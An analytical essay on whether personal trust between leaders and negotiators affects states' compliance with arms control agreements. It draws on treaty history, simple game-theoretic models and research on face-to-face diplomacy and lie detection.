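# Personal trust between negotiators and compliance with arms control agreements

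## Kinds of trust and what it means to comply

An arms control agreement is a bargain between states, usually rivals, to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. No world authority enforces such bargains. Each party gives up some military freedom and risks that the other will benefit from its restraint while violating the agreement. Governments manage that risk with inspections, data exchanges and the threat of responding to a violation in kind. Many negotiators say that it also matters how well they know their counterparts and how much they trust them.

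Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-4*, debated *Trusting Enemies*, a book by Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham on how leaders of hostile states come to trust each other. Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on how governments misread one another, opened with the puzzle that every negotiator he had spoken to thought personal relations with their counterparts mattered, yet most academic theory ignored the subject.

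Many practitioners have testified to the importance of personal relationships. Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo in 1987 that his dealings with Ronald Reagan had shown how much the "human factor" counts. John Kerry, the US secretary of state who negotiated the 2015 nuclear accord with Iran, recalled that he and his Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, ended every meeting laughing and convinced that they would be back. Holmes and Wheeler (2019) quote both men in *Social bonding in diplomacy*. They attribute scholars' neglect of such relationships to theories that explain events by power, institutions or norms and so give individuals only a small role.

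The sceptics have good reasons for doubt, though. Leaders lie, change their minds and lose office, and nobody can see what another person is thinking. *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, an article from Holmes's university, William & Mary, sets out this case before disputing it. Testimony also has a weakness, because a negotiator who has just closed a deal will tend to remember the relationship warmly, whether or not it helped.

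Interest in trust between rivals has grown lately. Holmes and Wheeler (2026), in *Interpersonal Diplomacy*, follow pairs of leaders through the Berlin and Cuban crises and through relations between India and Pakistan from 1984 to 1990. Wille, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, argue that rivals can build trust during a conflict by getting through it together. Most of this research is about crises and reconciliation. Whether states comply with arms control agreements is a narrower question that needs more precise definitions.

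### What trust is

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Not So Different After All* (Rousseau et al., 1998), a review that drew on psychology, sociology, economics and organisational research. It defines trust as "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what another party means to do or will do. The term applies only when there is something to lose and the parties depend on each other, so a government that would lose nothing if the other side cheated does not need to trust it.

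The political scientist Aaron Hoffman adapted the idea to relations between states. In his account, to trust people is to give them control over one's interests on a particular matter, believing but not knowing that they will protect those interests even when doing so harms their own. Hoffman also wanted researchers to study people's actions as well as their intentions. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) follow him in *Trust or verification*, using a leader's willingness to accept new vulnerabilities as the main test of whether that leader trusts another.

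Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka reject the test, arguing that people who really trust feel little or no vulnerability because trust removes the sense of risk. That may well describe Britain and the United States, but it fits rivals poorly, since a government negotiating missile cuts employs staff to list what could go wrong. Wheeler and colleagues reply that a leader can see a risk clearly and remain untroubled by it. A harder problem is that leaders accept vulnerability for reasons other than trust. A government that is short of money, or confident that its satellites would detect cheating, may agree to give up weapons while distrusting its partner.

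### Personal and impersonal trust

Interpersonal trust is one individual's expectation, based on knowing another person, that the other will not exploit a vulnerability. Calculative trust requires no acquaintance, because it is an estimate of how likely the other side is to cooperate given its interests and incentives. *The Dark Matter of World Politics* (Ku and Mitzen, 2022) summarises the political scientist Andrew Kydd's influential version, in which one state trusts another when it believes the other will reciprocate cooperation. An analyst can form that belief from budgets and deployment figures.

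Bonded trust is Wheeler's stronger form of interpersonal trust, in which two people stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Few pairs of leaders get that far, and there is a wide range between bonded trust and no trust. George H. W. Bush, for example, came away from the 1989 Malta summit thinking well of Gorbachev. Within months, as Wheeler notes in his reply to Jervis and colleagues, Bush was wondering whether he could believe Gorbachev's assurance that there would be no violence in the Baltic republics.

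Institutional trust is confidence in offices, rules and procedures, whoever holds the posts. A government may think a foreign president is a liar and still rely on an international inspectorate's reports. Ku and Mitzen add a deeper layer, system trust, which is the mostly unnoticed confidence that the world of states will continue to exist, rather than confidence in how well a particular body does its job. When two presidents sign a document, everyone in the room assumes that the signatures bind two countries. Without that assumption, a summit would produce only favours between two individuals, which would not reliably oblige anyone else. On this view, personal trust can matter to a treaty only because system trust is already in place.

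Rapport is looser than any of these. It means ease and goodwill between people who deal with each other, and it can exist without trust. Kerry and Zarif plainly had rapport, yet the Obama administration presented their accord at home as based on verification, not trust. Diplomats also create rapport on purpose. *Interpersonal Commitment* (Heimann and Kampf, 2024) argues that statesmen do favours or cultivate friendliness to create a sense of commitment they can use later. Some of the warmth may be an act, which Wheeler and Marcus Holmes call "fake bonding", and one motive is to lull the other leader into concessions.

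Janice Gross Stein, reviewing Wheeler's book in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, offered two cases in which personal relations did not match the outcome of negotiations. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, but their 1979 peace treaty has lasted for decades. Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un each said he trusted the other, but their second summit, at Hanoi in 2019, ended without a deal. Neither case is a clean test, because American mediators handled much of the negotiation between Egypt and Israel and, as Wheeler answered, no private records show what Trump and Kim really thought. Still, the two cases are enough to rule out the view that good personal relations are either necessary or sufficient for an agreement.

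### Trusting whom, and to do what

A leader may be sincere but unable to keep a promise. Wheeler therefore distinguishes trust as authenticity, the belief that the other person means no harm, from trust as capacity, the belief that he or she can carry out a promise. In 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and came to trust each other's intentions. Pakistan's military leaders then destroyed this chance to improve relations. If that account is right, Vajpayee was correct to think Sharif sincere but overestimated his power.

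Arms control brings several groups of people into contact, and each can learn different things. Heads of government can sound out each other's intentions but seldom know what happens inside a particular missile plant. Chief negotiators, who may spend years meeting each other, learn how a counterpart uses words and which concessions he can get his government to accept. Inspectors deal with the officers and engineers who run the sites.

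All of them act for a state, which raises the question of how much they can also act as individuals. For *Between the national and the personal*, Berkowitz, Heimann and Kampf recorded 27 conversations between Israel's president and newly arrived ambassadors, and found that the diplomats shifted between speaking for a country and speaking as themselves. Credential ceremonies differ greatly from missile negotiations, but the recordings are direct evidence of personal conduct in one of the most formal settings in diplomacy.

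Trust between two people does not automatically spread to their colleagues. Jervis pointed out that powerful figures who stay home during a summit miss the experience that is supposed to produce trust, and may keep objecting. Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer of Wheeler's book, called this the aggregation issue and thought the book had left it unsolved.

### Compliance and its neighbours

Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, uses the political scientist Oran Young's definition, under which a party complies when its actual behaviour "conforms to prescribed behavior" and violates when it departs significantly from what is prescribed. A party to an arms control agreement therefore complies if its behaviour matches its obligations while the agreement is in force, whatever its motives.

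A high rate of compliance is poor evidence that a treaty changed anything, and even weaker evidence that trust between its negotiators did. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance looked nearly perfect and the rules changed little. Former Soviet states met the limits in many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) uses such cases to distinguish compliance from implementation, which means passing laws and building agencies to carry out a commitment, and from effectiveness, which is how far a rule brings about the change its makers wanted. It makes a similar point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which many governments promise to continue not building nuclear weapons.

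Putnam's *Resurrecting Compliance* describes how arguments of this kind led many international relations scholars to drop compliance as a measure. Arms control scholars can't easily do the same, because governments quarrel about whether the other side is observing the limits. The sensible course is to keep measuring compliance without using it as a proxy for other outcomes.

Signing is the easiest outcome to observe, and most of the stories that leaders tell about personal chemistry concern it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. Compliance comes later. Washington and Moscow both declared that they had met the limits of New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by the deadline in February 2018. Durability is how long an agreement stays in force and the parties observe it, especially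 after its makers leave office. The peace between Egypt and Israel has outlasted both Sadat and Begin. Reducing danger is a separate outcome. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, but the superpowers went on to fit more warheads to each missile.

Failure also takes several forms. A party may cheat in secret, as Soviet officials did when they falsified their whale catches to appear within the quota. The parties may disagree about whether an ambiguous act is a violation, as when the Reagan administration accused Moscow in the 1980s of violating SALT I and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A party may withdraw openly, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Or the agreement may expire, as New START did in February 2026.

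Trust matters differently in each of these failures. A government that cheats in secret exploits it. A government that withdraws with notice or lets an agreement expire ends the limits, but it need not have deceived anyone. Ambiguity is the most common problem and the hardest to count. Simmons explains that governments often write agreements that can be read in several ways, act in deliberately unclear ways, or try to comply but fall short. Doubts may be about what the text means or about what happened. Being able to call a counterpart and believe the answer helps an official much more with these doubts than with a cheat who has prepared a story.

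### Evidence, fear and signals

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties comply. The evidence comes from satellites, data exchanges and site visits. Officials then decide whether it shows a violation, and whether the violation is large enough to matter militarily. They have to decide early enough for the other side to respond. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, writes that verification has two purposes, to deter would-be violators and to reassure parties that comply.

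Whether evidence of compliance reassures a state depends partly on who reads it. Wheeler and colleagues report that hardliners in the first Reagan administration assumed a Marxist-Leninist state would cheat, so they treated apparent Soviet compliance as a cover for the real violations. No amount of inspection could have satisfied an official who reasoned that way, which counts against the common idea that verification simply replaces trust. Inspection can also depend on trust, because a state that opens its bases to a rival's officers shows them things it would rather hide, and it may refuse unless it already expects them not to abuse the access. Wheeler and colleagues base their argument on this point, using as their case the 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

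Distrust can arise without malice. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which arms in turn. The Soviet Union professed defensive aims but configured its forces in Europe for offensive operations, and NATO governments paid more attention to the forces than to the stated aims. According to Wheeler (2007), in *Psychology Meets International Politics*, refusing to trust can feed an arms race between states that only wanted to be safe, but trusting the wrong government can bring severe losses.

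Soviet professions of peace were what theorists call cheap talk, statements that anyone can make without risk or commitment. A costly signal is an act that others believe because an insincere actor would not accept the risks or losses it involves. Sadat's journey to Jerusalem in 1977, where he recognised Israel before its parliament, is a standard example, but scholars disagree about how Israeli leaders interpreted it. Stein holds that most of Israel's senior leaders read his intentions correctly. Wheeler holds that Begin did not, and concludes that a signal is only as costly as its receiver thinks it is. Both may be right, since they are describing different people. If so, a costly signal still works only if the receiver is willing to interpret it generously, and knowing the sender might make the receiver more willing to do so.

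### From a meeting to a treaty that lasts

Personal trust can affect compliance only through a sequence of steps, any of which can fail. First, two people meet, and the meeting may go badly. After meeting Nikita Khrushchev at Vienna in 1961, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet leader had "just beat the hell out of me". If the meeting goes well, each person judges whether the other is sincere. That judgement may then affect whether they reach an agreement and on what terms, especially what inspections they will accept. Officials, most of whom were not in the room, then have to implement the agreement and settle the doubtful cases. Finally, the agreement has to survive the departure of the people who made it, because what two leaders knew about each other is of little use to successors who have never met.

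## Why a state keeps or breaks an arms control agreement

Governments sign an agreement and comply with it for different reasons. Trust in a counterpart is directly relevant to the decision to sign, but much less obviously relevant to the decision to comply.

### How much trust a deal requires

Two states each choose between limiting a weapon and continuing to build it. For each state, R is the value of mutual restraint, T of building while the other holds back, P of both building, and S of holding back while the other builds. A state that mainly wants security prefers mutual restraint to an advantage, so its R is larger than its T. An expansionist state has T larger than R and builds regardless of what the other side does. Neither government can see which kind of state it faces.

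Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, express Kydd's version of calculative trust as the probability, p, that the other state would rather reciprocate than exploit. On average, then, restraint is worth pR + (1 − p)S to a security-seeking state, and building is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good as building when

p ≥ (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Here P − S is how much worse off a state is if it complies and the other side cheats than if there were no agreement, and R − T is how much it gains by matching the other side's restraint instead of exploiting it. If being cheated would be disastrous, the threshold is close to certainty.

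If R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −4, the threshold is 5/6, so a leader has to be about 83% sure that the other side will comply. Inspections that expose cheating early enough for the victim to respond cut the loss to S = −1, which lowers the threshold to 2/3. A leader whose p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at a summit will sign if the deal includes the inspections and refuse if it doesn't. Without the summit, the leader would refuse even with inspections, because 0.5 is below both thresholds.

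The meeting matters only within a certain range of values, though. If inspections were good enough to raise S to 0, the threshold would be 1/2 and the leader could have signed without the meeting. If the meeting had raised p to 0.9, the leader would have signed without inspections. Whether verification replaces trust or needs it therefore depends on p and S, and the history of the INF Treaty gives some idea of what their values were.

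The other leader is making the same calculation and may build weapons out of fear, so one leader's confidence in the other's good intentions is not enough to sustain an agreement. An eager overture may even backfire. In the model in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025), when both players are almost certain that their partner is dishonest, each becomes less willing to cooperate as the other becomes more willing. Willingness on one side encourages it on the other only when the players think an honest partner is more likely.

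Costly signals can also build trust between leaders who do not know each other. Kydd (2000) finds in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that these signals work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The usual method is to start with a small deal. Its stakes must be high enough that a hostile state would rather cheat now than wait, and low enough that a security-seeking state dares to cooperate.

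With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, a state will accept a single deal only if it thinks the chance that its rival is benign is at least 1/2. A state that puts the chance at only 1/10 can still find a suitable first step, but that step has to be worth between 20% and 25% as much as the main bargain. If the chance is 1/3, the range is much wider, from two-thirds of the main bargain's value to twice its value. Kydd concluded that two security-seeking states can always find a way to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at the start. That is true in the model, but when trust is low, they have to judge the size of the first step very precisely.

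Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played the two-stage game for money in randomly matched pairs. Each player knew only the odds that the other was benign. Riskier gestures were better evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. But players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When the chance of a benign partner was only one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at moderate stakes. Initial trust therefore mattered more than it does for the model's rational players, so a good meeting could help more than the model implies. However, the players never met, so the experiment can't show whether a meeting would have given them the trust they lacked.

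### Why a signatory cheats

Once the agreement is in force, each government has an incentive to cheat. Let g be the gain from cheating, d the chance that the other side detects it, and L the loss if it does. L includes the lost benefits of the agreement, the harm from the rival's rearming, and damage to the state's reputation. A government that weighs only these factors complies if d × L is greater than g.

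If the chance of detection, d, is 0.3 and the loss if caught, L, is 40, the expected loss from cheating is 12. A leader who would gain 10 by cheating complies. A successor who would gain 15, perhaps because a new weapon has become available or the generals have more influence, cheats, even though the treaty, the inspectors and the penalty have not changed. The two people who signed may have trusted each other completely, but their trust does not affect the successor's calculation. To keep the successor in compliance, the other side would have to raise the chance of detection above 37.5% or the loss above 50.

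Trust does matter to compliance when a state might break an agreement out of fear rather than greed. A government with no wish to cheat may still stop complying if it comes to believe that the other side is cheating, because its p has then fallen below the threshold. A leader who knows and believes a counterpart may be able to calm that fear. The same relationship restrains a greedy state only if it changes the chance of detection, the penalty or the gain.

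### Punishing violations or managing them

Scholars disagree about how often governments make this calculation. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to comply with their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove it. They argue that reconsidering every obligation takes time and staff, so officials usually follow a rule once it exists. A treaty that took years to negotiate also already reflects the interests of the states that signed it, and governments feel bound by law, which is why they take such care over the wording. In their view, when a state falls short, the usual causes are an ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. This managerial view holds that the parties should treat most apparent violations as problems to solve together, and that punishment is seldom useful.

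Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue, much as the whaling quotas suggest, that this is because states mostly choose treaties that require little of them. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it takes a threat of greater punishment to deter them. In their model of a trade agreement, the threat of two periods of punishment can support a 5% cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

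Much of the Cold War record fits this enforcement view. SALT II's limits were easy to comply with because they would have let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40% between signing and 1985, and its total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear arsenals, are harder for the theory to explain because they required deep cuts and did not provide for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its earlier plans no longer indicate what it would have built without a treaty. That is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, since a defender can always say that a successful deep treaty was shallower than it looked.

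The naval treaties between the world wars provide better evidence of deliberate cheating. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by 20%. The treaty language on Pacific bases was vague enough to excuse a good deal, but a misunderstanding cannot explain ships that much too large. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged a firm response to those it knew of or suspected.

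An example in *On Compliance* also fits the enforcement view. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably not the edge, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction contributed to the Soviet decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside. Chayes and Chayes regard Krasnoyarsk as the one alleged Soviet arms control violation of the period that was beyond reasonable dispute. The link is speculative, but if it is right, tolerating the earlier radars encouraged a clear violation.

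If the enforcement view is correct, personal trust between negotiators should not affect compliance once researchers control for the chance of detection, the penalties for cheating and the temptation to cheat. Trust could do harm by making a government slow to punish violations. If it helps, it should do so by making the parties willing to sign a deeper agreement.

On the managerial view, personal relations should matter a good deal, but mainly among the officials who deal with questions about the text and about each other's conduct. Leaders should matter less, because bureaucracies keep following the rules by habit. Chayes and Chayes also quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, when meetings resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it. They found a violation of rules they had helped to write personally embarrassing. Such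 attachment to an agreement does not require trust in anyone on the other side, but it would fade as the drafters retired.

The two schools may be describing different violations. Consultation suits a disagreement about what a treaty term means, while threats suit a government that is hiding a weapons programme. But a government often has to respond before it knows which kind of violation it is facing.

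### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that with enough monitoring, the other side would detect cheating at once and respond, so there would be "no need for trust". Yet states agree to such monitoring so seldom that arms control is the exception and arms races are normal. Coe and Vaynman think this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state complies. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

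Inspections must therefore detect cheating well enough to deter it without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to use the information to attack or build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. The successor in the earlier example complies only if the chance of detection exceeds 37.5%. If inspections that produce more than a 30% chance would expose the state's air defences, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, even if both would be better off with a deal. If the state could safely accept inspections that produce a 50% chance, any level of inspection that produces a chance between 37.5% and 50% would work.

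Their formal model also takes account of speed, because a cheat may finish the weapon before anyone notices. In each period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring reveals an unfinished programme with probability τ. If the state would lose benefits B when caught, gain G from having the weapon, and pay k for the attempt, it complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]B ≥ λG − k,

leaving out the small discount for waiting one period. The state loses B even if the programme succeeds, since the model assumes that its rival then learns of the new weapon. Take B = 20, G = 60 and k = 1. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch it about 17% of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, monitoring has to catch it about 44% of the time. Weapons that a state can build quickly thus need much closer inspection, which is likely to expose more secrets.

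After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was meanwhile supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Better personal relations might have helped them understand the obstruction, but Saddam had good reason to distrust the inspections, and if a warmer relationship had led him to open the palaces, he could have been killed as a result.

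Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France saw "the bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Coe and Vaynman treat small excesses of tonnage as too marginal to matter. The cruisers that were 20% too large do not fit this view well, and they suggest that outside monitoring was good enough for the powers to reach an agreement but not to ensure that everyone observed it.

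Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses and states don't want to restrict the valuable civilian uses.

Technology can also ease the trade-off. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic weapons, but in 1972 they agreed to similar limits in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without visiting them. An outside inspectorate that reports only whether a state complies could help too, but it would require institutional trust: both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it.

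Their model gives personal trust a small role, partly because it assumes that each side already knows what the other stands to gain and lose. The only hidden fact is whether the inspected state is secretly building weapons. Real governments also have to guess what a rival would do with the secrets its inspectors learn, so Wheeler and colleagues' argument that inspection can depend on trust still applies.

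### Where personal trust could make a difference

Personal trust could affect a state's decision to sign, the inspections it accepts, or how it later weighs keeping the agreement against breaking it. Each possibility can be tested, provided that researchers account for leaders' tendency to meet when a deal is already close.

1. **Judging sincerity.** A good meeting should lead to an agreement mainly when a leader's confidence was already near the threshold and verification had limited the cost of being wrong. Private records should show the leader's opinion of the other side improving before the decision to sign. If it improves only afterwards, the agreement probably produced the trust.

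2. **Accepting inspection.** When the weapons and the secrets at stake are similar, negotiators who trust each other should agree to closer inspection than negotiators who do not. There is a rival explanation to rule out. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can itself make arms control possible. A new leader often brings both that uncertainty and a new personal relationship.

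3. **Detecting violations.** Closer access should make cheating easier to find, but a government that trusts its partner may look less carefully. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) models trust as a habit of checking a partner less once it has cooperated often enough. The habit benefits the individual who adopts it even when some partners build trust in order to exploit it. A state that overlooks a hidden missile force may not get another chance to learn. If trust weakens vigilance, governments should request fewer inspections as relations improve and take longer to discover violations.

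4. **Punishing violations.** NIPP (2026), an American policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations in order to protect the arms control process. If personal goodwill has the same effect, a government should respond more slowly and mildly to a trusted counterpart than to a stranger who commits the same violation. A counterpart who expects such leniency has less reason to comply. A leader who feels betrayed might instead respond more harshly, in which case trust would strengthen deterrence.

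5. **Resisting temptation.** A leader who has given a promise to someone he or she knows may find it harder to break than a successor would. If so, violations should become more common after the signers leave office, and the increase should be largest where their relationship was closest. If temptation, detection and penalties remain the same and compliance does too, the relationship was probably not what sustained it.

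6. **Settling doubtful cases.** Officials who know and believe each other should resolve ambiguous incidents faster and with fewer public accusations. They should have no such advantage when the other government has decided to cheat and has told its own negotiators nothing about it.

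## How meeting in person changes a leader's judgement

A leader deciding whether to sign an agreement has to estimate p, the chance that the other side will reciprocate. Budgets, deployments and costly signals affect this estimate, and in practice so does meeting the other leader in person. Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo claim only that leaders use the impressions they form in these meetings. Marcus Holmes claims that those impressions can be accurate. Wheeler thinks that two leaders who bond can then interpret each other's moves correctly, and he and Holmes have tried to explain why some pairs bond while others part as enemies. The evidence for Hall and Yarhi-Milo's claim is good, but the evidence for the other claims is thinner.

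### Impressions as evidence of sincerity

Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders judge a counterpart's sincerity partly by their personal impressions, which they take as credible evidence. Theories of signalling predict instead that leaders look for costly acts and discount everything else. Hall and Yarhi-Milo examine the evidence that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, used to judge German intentions in the late 1930s and that Reagan used to judge Soviet intentions in the late 1980s. They add the Vienna summit of 1961 to show that a meeting can also leave a leader with a worse opinion of the other side.

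Impressions carry so much weight partly because they are vivid. Later work by Yarhi-Milo, as summarised by Holmes and Wheeler, found that policymakers may favour what they learn in person over other information. But vivid evidence isn't always reliable. A prime minister will remember a handshake longer than a table of aircraft production, even if the table is a better guide to the other government's plans.

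Chamberlain flew to Germany three times in September 1938. After the first meeting, at Berchtesgaden, he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but that Hitler struck him as a man who would keep his word. At Munich two weeks later he agreed that Germany should have the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had told him he had no interest in the rest of the country. German troops occupied Prague the following March.

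Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was wrong, and he treated it as evidence. It is harder to say whether it changed British policy, because he wanted a settlement before they met, and people who badly want a deal tend to find their counterpart reliable. In her review of *Trusting Enemies*, van de Wetering (2018) notes that Wheeler calls the case "fiercely debated by historians". She complains that he should have examined it in more depth, since so much in his theory depends on leaders reading each other correctly. She also reports that Hall and Yarhi-Milo, whose theory describes how leaders judge sincerity, don't recommend the method and warn leaders to be "cautious" about their personal impressions.

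### Can leaders read intentions?

In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2013) argues that the human brain has specialised processes for working out what other people intend from cues they give in person. He disagrees with the many scholars of international relations who assume that a leader's intentions are hidden because anyone planning to cheat has a reason to sound sincere. On Holmes's account, the listener's brain uses a leader's expression, posture and tone to simulate the state of mind behind them, which makes the listener more certain of what the leader intends. Two leaders who both want to cooperate are then more likely to manage it, even if each has strong reasons for distrust. Holmes told William & Mary that telephone calls, cables and emails do not let people understand each other in the same way.

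*Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes 2018) applies the argument to meetings from Munich to the end of the Cold War. Holmes argues that these meetings let leaders reassure each other that their aims were defensive, or notice when the other side's aims were not. The book also covers meetings between Sergei Akhromeyev and William Crowe, the heads of the Soviet and American armed forces, so he does not limit the mechanism to heads of government.

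He says the clues are accurate only "under certain conditions", one of which is that the intention is specific. It should be easier to tell whether a counterpart means to accept a particular clause tomorrow than how he will regard the treaty in ten years. This is a problem for arms control, because compliance depends on conduct over many years, much of which the counterpart has not yet thought about.

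The proposed mechanism, which relies on mirror neurons, is in doubt. Mirror neurons, first found in monkeys, are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action, such as grasping food, and when it watches another animal do the same. *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* used brain imaging to argue that the corresponding areas in humans register the intention behind an action as well as the movement. Holmes extends this claim from simple actions to what a leader intends to do with an army.

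*Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* disputes the argument even for simple actions, saying that mirroring may contribute to understanding an intention but is neither necessary nor sufficient. People can yawn when somebody else yawns without understanding that the other person is bored. They can also infer an intention when there is no movement to mirror. Someone who hears that Johnny has bought crackers, chocolate and marshmallows can guess that he plans to make s'mores. Most intentions that matter in arms control also involve no movement that a negotiator could mirror. For example, a government's plan to keep a few missiles in a forest does not correspond to any particular gesture by its president.

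Part of the dispute arises because, as Catmur (2014) points out in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, researchers have used "action understanding" to mean perceiving an action, identifying its goal, or working out why the person is doing it. Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, tested the first and last of these separately. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, one of the mirror regions, while people watched hand actions and had to identify either the action or the intention behind it. They found that the region helped people identify actions but not intentions. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons*, a survey of research from 1996 to 2024, finds that such criticism, notably by Gregory Hickok, has made the field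 more cautious.

These results weaken Holmes's explanation more than his main claim, since people do work out each other's intentions much of the time, whatever the mechanism. The important question for a summit is how often they get it right when the other person may be lying, and psychologists can measure that without knowing which part of the brain is involved.

### How well people detect lies

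Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Bond and DePaulo say this ability is not trivial, because the effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists have measured in this way.

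A president who thinks he is an unusually good judge of character is probably wrong. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* uses Bond and DePaulo's figures to compare novices with people whose work should have given them practice, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists. Both groups averaged between 53% and 55% accuracy. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which covered 247 samples and found almost no stable differences in people's ability to detect lies. Speakers vary more in how believable they seem than listeners do in how perceptive they are, so a summit with a gifted liar is dangerous for nearly any leader.

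People may detect lies poorly because they have mistaken ideas about how liars behave, an explanation set out in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011). Training would help if that were the whole problem, but *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of research have not found a single reliable non-verbal sign of lying. Holmes cites the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who made famous the idea that fleeting "micro-expressions" give liars away, but the review finds no scientific support for it. If there are so few signs to see, watching a counterpart more closely won't help a leader much.

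Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little a judgement of this quality should change p. Suppose a leader starts at 0.5, hears the other leader promise to comply, and judges the promise sincere. People judge 61% of true statements to be true, but they also judge 53% of lies to be true. So p should rise to

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.53) ≈ 0.54.

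If the leader judges the promise false, p should fall to about 0.45. In the earlier example, p had to rise from 0.5 to 0.7 for the summit to tip the decision to sign, which would take about six independent favourable judgements. Six impressions of the same man over one weekend are far from independent, because someone who lies well in one conversation will probably lie well in the next.

Laboratory figures on lie detection may not apply to summits. Leaders can meet repeatedly, ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with intelligence reports, although the comparison would work nearly as well with a written answer. They also have more practice at deception than most experimental subjects, and more to gain from it. I would not expect these differences to cancel out exactly, but this research contains no evidence that politicians are unusually good at detecting lies.

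Holmes's argument is strongest where both leaders are telling the truth. In 1983 NATO ran Able Archer, an exercise that simulated escalation to an attack on the Soviet Union. Reagan was certain that nobody would mistake it for a real attack, but Soviet commanders readied their nuclear forces. Holmes told William & Mary that the episode convinced Reagan he had to meet a Soviet leader and explain that he had no plan to attack. The human tendency to believe people helps two frightened governments when both mean what they say, although it served Chamberlain badly.

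Holmes's answer, as van de Wetering reports it, is that Chamberlain did mirror Hitler's emotions but failed to follow what he had sensed to its logical conclusion. Chamberlain's letter about Hitler's ruthless face fits that reading. But he based his policy on the wrong conclusion, and if a correct cue followed by a wrong conclusion counts in favour of face-to-face diplomacy, it is hard to see what would count against it.

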